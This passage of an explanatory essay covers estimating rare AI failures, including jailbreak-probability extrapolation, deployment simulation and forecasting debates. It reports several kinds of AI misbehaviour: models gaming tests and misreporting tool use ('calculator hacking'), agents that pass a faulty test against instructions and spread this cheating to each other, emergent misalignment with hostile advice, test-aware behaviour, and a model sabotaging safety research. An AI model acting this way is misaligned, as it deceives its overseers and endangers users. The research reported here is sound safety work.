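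For those, the company needs a rough idea of the likelihood. A $3 million safeguard that always works breaks even here at a yearly chance of 0.6%, so the security team can know it should buy the safeguard without knowing whether the chance is 2% or 10%. The team is stuck only when its plausible range runs from well below 0.6% to well above it, as it does for the hospital attack.

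## How far rare AI failures can be estimated

The security team can't decide what to do about the hospital attack because its estimates of the likelihood range from 0.1% to 5% a year. Better measurement could narrow some ranges like this enough to make a decision possible. How much it helps depends mainly on how rare the failure is and whether testers can provoke it repeatedly.

### What a clean test record shows

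Suppose the company gives its assistant 10,000 test requests and gets no dangerous answers. If each request independently has a probability p of producing one, the chance that n requests all pass is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

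p ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 clean tests, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.03%. If people used the assistant 100 million times a day, that rate would mean 30,000 dangerous answers a day. The true number could be zero, but the tests can't rule out 30,000. To rule out more than one a day, the company would need 300 million clean tests. A single failure among them would raise the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of tests.

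Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini argued that nobody could demonstrate the very low failure rates required of some safety-critical systems. They recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that a requirement of less than one failure in a billion hours had directly prompted their argument. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating that rate takes 3 billion hours of operation without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one copy of the software or 340 years for a thousand copies running at once.

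Littlewood and Strigini also considered other evidence, such as how fast reliability improves as engineers fix bugs, how the parts of a system fit together, and whether its makers followed good practice. Combining this evidence supports stronger claims than testing alone, but they concluded that it still cannot show that a system is as reliable as it needs to be.

A Bayesian calculation shows why. If all failure rates seem equally plausible before the test, then after t hours without a failure, the probability of another s hours without one is t/(t + s). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the probability of getting through the next 1,000 without one is therefore one half, and the probability of getting through the next billion is about one in a million. Anyone who is confident about the next billion hours got nearly all of that confidence from somewhere other than the test.

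The limit matters for failures that the company can't tolerate even once. It isn't a problem for wrong answers that cost a dollar each, because the company can tolerate 30,000 of those.

### When use differs from the tests

The 3/n rule assumes that real requests resemble the test requests. Suppose the assistant fails on 1% of requests about medicine doses, and these make up 0.1% of the tests. The failure rate in testing is 0.001%, so 10,000 tests have a 90% chance of finding no failures. If a pharmacy chain then adopts the assistant and dosage questions rise to 10% of use, the failure rate becomes 0.1%. That is more than three times the rule's upper limit of 0.03%, although the assistant hasn't changed. Attackers raise the failure rate further because they look for requests that fail.

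The model may also behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, when prompted to judge whether conversations were tests, labeled 5.4% of real conversations as tests and almost 100% of those from traditional evaluations.

OpenAI addresses this by replaying recent conversations with an existing model. It removes the last answer from each, has the new model write a replacement, and counts how often the new model misbehaves. GPT-5.2 classified the replayed conversations as tests only 5.1% of the time, about as often as it did real ones.

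In the full paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compare such forecasts with what happened after release, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates. Across the releases they studied, the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

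For GPT-5.4, simply assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would occur at the same rate as in the previous model gave forecasts that were no worse on average than those from replaying conversations. But replaying conversations gave the better forecast for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and these are the changes a company most needs to know about before a release.

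Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live system, such as how the model's tools responded. They calculate that without those differences, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because engineers can fix a simulation more easily than they can predict how people will use a new model. But all the models came from one series, and the paper warns against assuming that the method would work after a sudden jump in what a model can do.

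Replaying conversations can't measure very rare failures, because it still relies on counting them. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. At 100 million messages a day, a failure just below that rate would occur nearly 500 times a day. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of a million.

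### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

To estimate rarer failures, researchers need to learn more from each test than whether the model failed. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2025) is early work on this, using small models that always gave their most likely output. It compared two methods: searching for inputs that lead to the rare output, and extrapolating from the model's internal numbers. Both beat plain sampling, and searching worked better than extrapolating.

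Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tackled the jump from a small test to large-scale use. Most of them worked at Anthropic. Their method relies on the fact that a language model can answer the same query differently each time, so a query that it refuses today might still get a dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. The method has five steps:

1. Choose a behaviour that a program can recognise, and collect some hundreds of queries of the kind the model will receive.
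2. For each query, estimate the probability that an answer shows the behaviour. Jones and colleagues call this the elicitation probability.
3. Keep the ten queries with the highest probabilities.
4. Convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and plot it against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
5. Fit a straight line through the ten points, extend it to rarer queries, and convert the scores back into probabilities.

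The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For a wide class of distributions, the share of cases above a high score shrinks exponentially as the score rises, so the logarithm of that share falls in a straight line. Jones and colleagues argue that the distribution of these scores should belong to that class, and their plots mostly support this.

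If the points do lie on a line, every tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the logarithm of the riskiest query's probability by the same proportion. Suppose that among 100 queries, the riskiest has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a dangerous answer. Written as a power of ten, this is 10^−6. If the exponent shrinks by 30% with each tenfold increase, the forecast looks like this:

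| Number of queries | Exponent | Chance of a dangerous answer to the riskiest query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 | −4.2 | 1 in 16,000 |
| 10,000 | −2.94 | 1 in 870 |
| 100,000 | −2.06 | 1 in 114 |
| 1 million | −1.44 | 1 in 28 |

A company that tested 1,000 of these queries once each would almost certainly see nothing wrong. From the forecast, it would learn that a million queries will probably include one that works about once in 28 tries. Small errors in the slope of the line change this forecast a lot. Starting from the same 1 in 16,000, the forecast is 1 in 141 if the exponent shrinks by 20% each time, and 1 in 8 if it shrinks by 40%.

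### How accurate the extrapolations were

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each topic. The researchers made forecasts from a small sample of these and compared them with the rest. When they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for the riskiest query were within a factor of ten of the actual value, compared with 72% across all the sample sizes they tried.

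The average error across all sizes was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of the errors were no more than tenfold, the other 28% must have averaged at least 3.5 powers of ten, or a factor of about 3,000. Most of these probabilities were tiny, so even such errors were small in absolute terms (the average difference was under two percentage points). A company could tolerate them if it only wants to know whether any query will work more than half the time, but not if it multiplies the probability by hundreds of millions of uses.

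The method did better in a more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with an average error of a factor of about 1.5. In this test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and checked them for useful information instead of calculating the probability of one fixed sentence. When no test query worked more than half the time but some later query did, the method gave a correct warning 75% of the time. But this test was smaller, with at most 10,000 queries.

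The researchers also checked how often their forecasts underestimated the risk, since a forecast that is too low makes a system seem safer than it is. In the main test, their forecasts were too low 34% of the time. Forecasts made by fitting a normal curve to all the scores were too low 72% of the time. This shows that judging the worst cases by the typical ones can lead to more underestimates.

All these results have three limits. The largest extrapolation was by a factor of 1,000, but a company that tests 1,000 queries and expects 100 million needs a factor of 100,000. Jones and colleagues think the line would extend that far, but they couldn't check it. They drew the test queries and the later ones from the same source, so the results don't cover users who change their habits or attackers who adapt. With only ten points to fit, an unlucky sample can give the line the wrong slope.

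Someone also has to name the behaviour before testing starts, so the method can improve a poor measurement of a grey swan but can't find a black swan.

### Newer estimates of rare outputs

Extrapolation needs good elicitation probabilities to start from, and plain sampling is an expensive way to get them. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the cost by making a second, less safe version of the model. They adjust its internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from that version, and correct for the difference. Each harmful answer counts in proportion to

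probability of the answer under the original model / probability under the unsafe version

Suppose 100 of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and each is 2,000 times less likely under the original model. The estimate for the original is then 100/500 × 1/2,000, or one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 answers drawn from the original model would have a 95% chance of including no harmful ones. In the researchers' experiments, this method matched the results of plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

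The study also shows that a single harmless answer can be misleading. When the researchers took the most likely answer to each of 313 harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When they drew 10,000 answers per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Rewording a request also changed the risk. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the chance that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% after an ordinary paraphrase. An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how the model will respond when thousands of people make the same request in their own words.

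Angell and colleagues next used their estimates to forecast the worst case among requests they had set aside, and the forecasts were accurate. This test was easier than the one Jones and colleagues used. Angell's team split 7,725 paraphrases at random, 30% for fitting and 70% for checking, so the checking group was only a little over twice as large as the fitting group and contained rewordings of many of the same requests. The method also needs access to the model's weights and depends on another AI model to judge which answers are harmful.

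In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate how rare extreme answers are without using a model's weights. They find the prompts that produce the most extreme answers, generate similar prompts whose answers are at least as extreme, and repeat. If they keep the worst tenth each time, the prompts left after four rounds represent 0.1^4, or one in 10,000, of the original mix. They tested this on answers that run on far too long, in models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and needed as few as 200 queries per estimate. But their prompts are strings of word fragments picked by a formula. The results can be used to rank models under identical conditions, but they say the results should not be read as rates in real use.

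Another approach is to change the AI so that its worst behaviour is easier to forecast. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes training AI agents so that a Jones-method forecast from a small set of tasks matches the worst case in a larger set. This could make the risk of a grey swan easier to estimate. But a predictable agent can still be dangerous, and the forecast still depends on new tasks resembling the old ones.

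### What experts and forecasters think

Testers can't run an AI catastrophe thousands of times, so estimates of its probability rely on human judgment. The largest comparison of such estimates began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for a tournament on threats to humanity. They included experts on those threats and superforecasters, people with a proven record on short-range questions. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes how participants made forecasts and tried to persuade one another.

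According to the Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, the median expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Months of structured debate between the two groups hardly narrowed the gap.

Waiting won't soon show which group is right either. If each group's estimated risk is spread evenly over the years to 2100, the experts' figure comes to about 0.04% a year and the superforecasters' to about 0.005%. At those rates, the four years since the tournament should raise the odds in favor of the lower figure by only about 0.1%.

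We can check the groups' answers to easier questions. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. These 38 covered subjects such as renewable energy, nuclear weapons and AI benchmarks. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, which gives little reason to prefer either group's figure for extinction.

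Both groups underestimated AI progress. The Longterm Wiki reports that experts had given an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%, to advances that did happen. These errors were not independent, since the same unexpectedly fast progress caused all of them. The superforecasters were further off about the speed of AI, which is some reason to think their extinction estimate was too low. It isn't a strong reason, because someone who misjudges how soon AI will pass a mathematics test can still be right about whether people will keep control of it.

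By 2026, superforecasters no longer expected slower AI progress than experts did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts of when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. Experts expected that models would handle 3.4-hour tasks at that success rate by the end of 2026, and superforecasters expected 3.5-hour tasks, up from 1.5 hours at the time of the survey.

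Some surveys ask questions whose answers nobody can score for decades. One solution is to ask people to predict what other respondents or later experts will say. That can reward agreement even when everyone is wrong, and the answers are easy to misread. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report on the expert panel it launched in 2025 after readers objected to how it had presented a question of this type, according to the discussion below *Introducing LEAP*.

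Economists tend to worry about a different AI risk, an investment crash. Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026) mentions extinction but is mainly about the investment boom. It introduces a September 2026 poll of economists, which included a question about how worrying it was that the largest cloud companies were set to invest around $800 billion that year. Goldman Sachs expected AI investment to reach 2.8% of US output in 2028, compared with peaks of 2% to 5% in earlier technology booms. An investment crash is also a grey swan, but economists have a few precedents to reason from, in railways and the internet, while the extinction forecasters have none.

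### The exchange between Taleb and Tetlock

People have long disagreed about whether to use forecasters for extreme events at all. In 2022 Taleb and two co-authors called superforecasting a "masquerade", arguing that it used sports-like tournaments where extreme value theory was needed. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research produced the superforecasters, wrote a reply with two colleagues.

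In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) say that their forecasting tournaments were never meant to measure extremes. US intelligence agencies sponsored the tournaments to improve answers to questions that would resolve soon, and the organisers picked events with a probability between 10% and 90%. On more than 400 such questions over four years, the superforecasters' average error scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of the groups they competed with. Tetlock and colleagues accept that there are sound statistical reasons to expect this advantage to shrink towards zero as events become rarer, but nobody has measured how fast it would shrink.

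Their main counterargument is that Taleb needs probabilities too, if only to dismiss the claims of catastrophic risk that he agrees are frivolous. They add that better estimates would help governments set priorities. They ask what a US president might have done in late 2019 if early warnings had raised his estimate of the chance of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%, and if he had known how accurate his briefers had been in the past.

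Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, answer that the probability of exceeding a threshold says very little about the loss. Write P(K) for the probability that a loss exceeds K. The contribution of such losses to the average is

K × P(K) + the sum of P(x) over all sizes x above K

where the sum is an integral. The first term treats every loss above the threshold as if it were exactly K. The second adds the amount by which losses exceed it, and under a power law with tail exponent α it equals K × P(K)/(α − 1).

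Suppose a forecaster knows that the yearly chance of a loss above $1 billion is 1%. The first term is then $10 million. With an exponent of 1.5, the second term is $20 million, so these losses add $30 million to the yearly average. With an exponent of 1.1, the second term is $100 million and the total is $110 million. With an exponent of 1 or less, the average is infinite. Taleb and colleagues put the exponents for wars and pandemics well below 1.

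"White, Grey and Black Swans in AI Risk" also proves a new result, that a modest error in probability can correspond to a very large error in size when the distribution is fat-tailed. If a forecaster gives an event ten times its true probability, its size differs from that of an event that really has the forecast probability by a factor of 10^(1/α), where α is the tail exponent. This factor is 4.6 when α is 1.5 and 100 when α is 0.5.

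This is a good argument against judging a catastrophe by its probability alone. But Taleb and colleagues overstate the point when they say that skill at predicting P(K) gives "no information" about the loss. In their example, the expected loss is proportional to P(K) for any given exponent above 1. They reply that the exponent may not stay fixed. A change that makes large losses rarer can also make them larger, so the expected loss can rise while the probability falls. A planner therefore needs both figures, and forecasters could supply the probability if they were good at estimating very small ones.

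There is little evidence that forecasters' very small probabilities are accurate. The 3/n rule applies to forecasters as well as to AI models. If a group gave a 0.1% chance to each of 400 independent events and none of them happened, the upper limit on the true average rate would be 3/400, or 0.75%. This record could not show whether the group's probabilities were right or seven times too low. Showing that the true rate is no higher than 0.1% would take about 3,000 events, none of which happened.

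Tetlock and colleagues cite a 2013 paper by Taleb and Tetlock as recognising that the two approaches complement each other, but Taleb and colleagues say it makes the opposite point. Their positions are closer than the tone suggests, because Tetlock's group doesn't claim that forecasters have demonstrated skill at predicting extreme events. They disagree about whether it is worth trying to develop that skill. Tetlock's group has the better case, since applying even Taleb's precautionary principle requires some way to discard far-fetched threats.

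### Which AI risks have usable estimates today

An estimate is usable if every value in its plausible range would lead to the same decision. The $3 million safeguard against a $500 million loss breaks even if the yearly chance of the loss is 0.6%. If the best estimate is 0.01% and it could be up to ten times too low, the true figure is at most 0.1%, and the company can skip the safeguard. An estimate of 0.3% with the same margin would not settle the decision, because the true figure could be as high as 3%.

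| Status | AI risks | Basis for the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| White | Wrong answers, and known misbehaviour in more than about one in 200,000 messages | Counts from real or replayed use, with a typical error of 1.5 times |
| Grey, with a usable estimate | A named dangerous output that testers can recognise, at up to 1,000 times the number of queries tested | Extrapolation from the riskiest queries, usually within ten times |
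| Grey in name only | The attack on a hospital chain, loss of control over an AI system, human extinction | Judgements that can differ by 8 to 50 times, with no record to check them against |

A white swan in this table turns grey when the company replaces the model or lets the assistant move money, because the old counts come from a system that no longer exists. It stays grey until new records accumulate. Models change often enough that risks from the most advanced ones may usually be grey.

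Even the estimates in the bottom row can be enough to make some decisions. If a precaution against extinction is worth taking at a probability of 0.1%, it is worth taking whether the experts' 3% or the superforecasters' 0.38% is closer to the truth. But these estimates are only weak evidence that the true probability is above 0.1%, because neither group has a track record on questions of this kind.

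The hospital attack doesn't fit any single row of the table. The team's step-by-step scenario relied on three uncertain percentages, so its highest estimate of the yearly chance of an attack was 64 times its lowest. The new methods apply to one of the three, the share of attempts that get past the assistant's safeguards, because testers can send the assistant as many harmful requests as they like. If testing settled that percentage completely, the estimate would still range from 0.25% to 4%, a factor of 16. The other two percentages depend on the criminals and the hospitals, which the company can't learn about by testing its own assistant.

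## Whether AI has produced events nobody had listed

All of these estimation methods need someone to name the failure first. How much that matters depends on how often AI does something nobody had named. Four recent surprises provide some evidence, but people judge such cases badly in hindsight, because an event few expected soon looks obvious.

### A test that resists hindsight

Four questions help to keep hindsight out:

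1. Did anyone describe this kind of event in print before it happened?
2. Who described it?
3. What probability did they give it?
4. Did the people who had to make decisions about it know of the description?

An event was grey if the decision-makers knew of a description of it beforehand. It was black to some people if a description existed but the decision-makers had never come across it, and black to everyone if nobody had written one.

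A description counts only if it gives the type of system, what triggers the event and what happens next, in enough detail for a tester to look for it.

A search can find an early description of an event but can't prove that none exists, so the label "black to all" is always provisional. An early description may also be a lucky guess, because so many people publish predictions about AI. If 1,000 people each predict a different event that has a 1% chance of happening, about ten will be right, and they will look far-sighted even if everyone was guessing. So it matters who made a prediction and what probability they gave.

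### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025 Jan Betley of Truthful AI, a non-profit research group, and his colleagues reported an accidental finding, described in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). The team had been studying whether language models can describe their own habits. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained it further on a small set of examples, in this case 6,000 requests for code, each with an answer that had a security flaw. Nothing in the examples mentioned the flaws.

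The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. It wrote that AI should enslave humans. In reply to a prompt about being fed up with a husband, it suggested baking him muffins laced with antifreeze. It gave answers like these 20% of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9% on a larger set, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. The team called the effect emergent misalignment.

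Owain Evans, who directs Truthful AI, describes the control experiments in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*. When the team removed the flaws from the code, the hostility disappeared. It also mostly disappeared when the flaws stayed but the user had asked for them, for example for a class on computer security. So the trigger seems to be secretly giving flawed code to a trusting user, rather than the flawed code itself.

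Before publishing, the team surveyed researchers who hadn't heard the results, and those researchers did not expect them. After publication, some people on Twitter replied that everyone had seen it coming. *on emergent misalignment*, a commentary on the reaction, says that most of these people were misreporting what they had thought before.

The survey is unusually good evidence because people answered before they knew the outcome. But Evans calls it "a little survey", and it can't rule out that a minority of researchers would have predicted the result. If 30 researchers had answered and none had expected the result, the 3/n rule would still allow for up to 10% of the field expecting it.

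Evans knows of no earlier theory that predicted emergent misalignment. The nearest candidate is probably the "Waluigi effect", the idea that training a model to play a helpful character also makes the opposite character easier to bring out. This idea circulated on LessWrong from 2023, but it doesn't explain why Betley's team found emergent misalignment even in models that hadn't yet been trained to be helpful. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) mention research in which models trained on wrong answers to trivia questions became toxic, "a phenomenon later termed" emergent misalignment, so somebody may have seen a version of it before it had a name.

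A broad entry such as "the AI becomes misaligned" was on many lists by 2025, but it would not have helped much, because a security team working from it would probably have tested for the wrong thing. When the fine-tuned model rated its own alignment at only 40 out of 100, the researchers tried the obvious test of asking for a napalm recipe, and the model refused. It became hostile only when asked innocent questions, such as what to do when bored. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports that a standard set of harmful requests gave no strong sign of the problem.

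So emergent misalignment was a black swan for everyone, or very nearly everyone. Confidence in this conclusion is only moderate because of the trivia experiment and the small survey.

### Explaining it afterwards

Taleb's third feature of a black swan is that people explain it after it happens, and researchers have explained emergent misalignment in several ways. Evans suggests that a model fits the training examples by changing the character it plays. Characters who are bad in general are common in the text the model learned from, while a character who is helpful with everything except Python code is very odd.

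Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found support for this inside GPT-4o. They split the model's internal activity into 2.1 million features and looked for those that had grown stronger after training on bad advice. Ten features had the most control over the misalignment. Strengthening one they called a "toxic persona" made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in fine-tuned models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, matched such features in other models to a million web documents and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

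These explanations are plausible, and the steering experiments are good evidence that the features help cause the behaviour, but researchers can't yet use them to predict it. Rao and colleagues reproduced the effect in a smaller model and at first thought that 40 good examples could reverse it, but most of the rapid recovery disappeared when they made the good answers as short as the bad ones. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that the measured rate depends on who judges the answers, the judge's cutoff and the questions asked. The 20% and 5.9% rates are therefore not fixed properties of the model, and a company couldn't use either to forecast how often its own assistant would turn hostile.

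### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

The abilities of language models have also surprised people. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks, including multi-digit arithmetic, on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called these abilities emergent because nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from smaller models.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the choice of measure had created many of the jumps. Suppose a task needs a ten-digit answer and the model gets each digit right independently with probability p. The chance that the whole answer is right is p^10:

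| Each digit right | Whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

Whole-answer accuracy stays near zero until the model gets about 70% of digits right, then climbs steeply, even though per-digit accuracy improves steadily throughout.

Even with this reply, the jump is still real for some people. A criminal whose attack needs ten correct steps in a row gains little from a model that gets 70% of steps right but a great deal from one that gets 95% right. The reply does show that someone who tracks the individual steps can see the jump coming.

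By 2026 the dispute had spread from abilities to behaviour. Rao and colleagues point out that alignment has no smooth, well-calibrated measure, because AI judges tend to give yes-or-no verdicts. So nobody can yet check with such a measure, as Schaeffer's group did for arithmetic, whether emergent misalignment is as abrupt as it looks.

The disputed abilities appeared on sets of problems that people had written beforehand, and writing a test for an ability puts it on a list. People did not know when models would gain these abilities, so we can be fairly confident that they were grey swans. The same goes for more recent shocks. In July 2025 several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that mathematicians were shocked because few had expected the models to get that good that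 quickly, but forecasters had been asking about the contest for years.

An ability that nobody had thought to test wouldn't appear on any graph, though, so this evidence can't show how many such abilities there are.

### AI-found attacks on cryptography

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published results on lattice cryptography that an unreleased model had found. Lattice cryptography protects data with hard problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions, and several US standards meant to resist quantum computers rely on it. The main result is a quantum algorithm that solves some of these problems in "quasi-polynomial" time, so the number of steps grows much more slowly with the size of the problem, n, than experts had believed. Doubling n from 256 to 512 raises the number of steps from 2^64 to 2^81 under the simplest quasi-polynomial formula, n^(log₂ n), compared with 2^256 to 2^512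 under an exponential formula, 2^n.

The real algorithm has far larger exponents. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a review group of cryptographers, estimates that breaking even the smallest versions of the standards would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits. Older attacks need much less computation but are still far from feasible. CIRG expects the new attack to improve, but leaves open whether any improvement will reduce the computation needed to break the standards people use. NIST (2026), which sets those standards, said on 3 December that it remained confident in them.

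People had been describing this kind of event for decades. AI Frontiers published the most direct warning, and most of the earlier entries here come from its account:

- In 1995 the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo described a possible world, which he named Minicrypt, where strangers can't agree on a secret in public without an eavesdropper working it out.
- In 2022 researchers broke SIKE, a scheme meant to resist quantum computers, in an hour on an ordinary PC. It had already passed NIST's early tests.
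- In February 2023 Thomas Braun, in the mailing-list thread *Hypothetical scenario; Post AI cryptography?* (2023), discussed what to do if an AI could break cryptography made by humans.
- In July 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found a better attack on HAWK, another candidate for the standards. According to Anthropic's *discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, this took 60 hours and cut the scheme's key strength in half, after two years of expert review.
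- On 9 September 2026 Govind Pimpale warned in AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026) that AI mathematics might break public-key encryption altogether, including the new kinds.

Pimpale argued that developers can train models on ciphers much as they train them on code, because an attack on a cipher either recovers the key or doesn't. They can also start with weakened ciphers and make them gradually harder. But he gave no probability, writing only that AI "appears to have a real shot" at showing that every relevant scheme is breakable. His article appeared 12 weeks before the lattice results, so on its own it is weak evidence that people had listed such an event in advance.

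The decision-makers already knew of the danger. NIST has experts attack each candidate for years because some will fail, and the move to new standards had begun because quantum computers might break the old ones. The cryptography blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) adds that the July attack on HAWK extended existing tools and didn't need fundamentally new mathematics. Only the finder was new, so the lattice results were, with high confidence, grey swans.

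A separate discovery is harder to classify. On 2 December, US agencies disclosed that AI companies had found weaknesses in cryptography now in use (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). Three days later, Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at each company had separately found some of these weaknesses while testing unreleased models. Both companies had planned to move to the new cryptographic standards in several years, but now plan to do so in the first half of 2027. The agencies and the companies said there was no immediate threat to the public. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda (2026) infers from the government's advice that 256-bit elliptic curves, a widely used family of codes, are probably broken or much weaker than experts thought.

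This also looks like a grey swan, since cryptographers know that nobody has proved these codes secure. That classification is less certain because the companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates, so outsiders can't check whether Pimpale's warning came before the discovery or whether the type of flaw would have surprised experts.

### Cheating that spreads between AI agents

Companies increasingly use teams of AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks). In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to test whether one agent's cheating spreads to the others. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test was faulty, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade cheating and told the agent to report any task it couldn't complete. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote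 code to pass the faulty test anyway.

In most experiments, agents could also read a record of their teammates' code. The figures below are for OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna and come from several experiments, so the comparisons are rough.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates | 7% |
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed its acceptance | 68% |
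| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem later in the same conversation: 70% did so, compared with 32% of those whose first problem came with an empty record. The gap nearly vanished when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. Models differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

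Vaid then linked agents into networks of 256, where each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours. In each network, one planted agent cheated in every round. On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Across the networks, agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, while the rest cheated 2% of the time.

The evidence that cheating spreads through large networks comes from a single programming problem. On the other problem Vaid used, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Not all the cheating was copied, either. At the start, only six agents in each network could see the planted cheat, but about 21 of the 191 unplanted agents (11%) cheated. Vaid suggests that the others probably did so because they had seen honest teammates fail the faulty test. In another experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates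 fail it, while none of those with an empty record did.

Vaid cites three studies from 2026 that had already shown cheating spreading between agents, though in two of them the researchers first induced one agent to cheat. Vaid also started from decades of research on how people copy rule-breaking that a group approves of, and wrote down a predicted range for each result before running each experiment. No other case here has numerical predictions made before the event.

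So we can say with high confidence that this kind of event was a grey swan, but its rate is still very uncertain. One of the earlier studies found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, whereas in Vaid's experiments the Claude model was the one that never cheated. The copying of rejected code may have been a black swan to some people, since a company that has an AI reviewer reject bad code might not have considered that other agents would read that code and copy it.

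### Surprising findings and harmful events

A black swan must have a high impact, which a surprising paper doesn't have by itself. The table shows how unexpected each case was separately from what has actually happened.

| Case | Verdict | Confidence | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | Black to all, or nearly, in February 2025; grey since | Moderate | Hostile answers in experiments |
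| Sudden abilities | Grey | Fairly high | Unexpectedly good test results |
| Lattice results | Grey | High | A mathematical result, with no practical attack |
| Weaknesses in cryptography now in use | Probably grey | Low to moderate | Early replacement of working systems |
| Cheating between agents | Grey; one detail perhaps black to some | High | Broken rules in experiments |

Emergent misalignment was an unlisted finding but not a black swan, though it showed how one could have happened. Suppose that in 2024 the company had fine-tuned its AI assistant on transcripts that happened to include a lot of bad financial advice, and the assistant had begun telling lonely customers to harm themselves. The security team would have had no reason to check for that. Since 2025, the team has been able to add this behavior to its list and test for it with a few dozen harmless questions.

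It is unclear how likely such an accident is. Wang and colleagues produced broad misalignment by fine-tuning on bad advice that an AI had written for the purpose. Ordinary human-written text produced it only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. But Evans describes an Anthropic study that used something close to the company's normal training. A Claude model learned to cheat on coding tasks, became misaligned more generally, and tried to sabotage safety research when set to work on a real codebase.

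Evans also describes a case that nobody planned. Anthropic keeps internal models without the usual safeguards to measure what dangerous help a model could give. Some of these turned out to have malicious tendencies of their own, and Evans says the people using them hadn't realised. Listing a risk doesn't help people who haven't checked their own systems for it.

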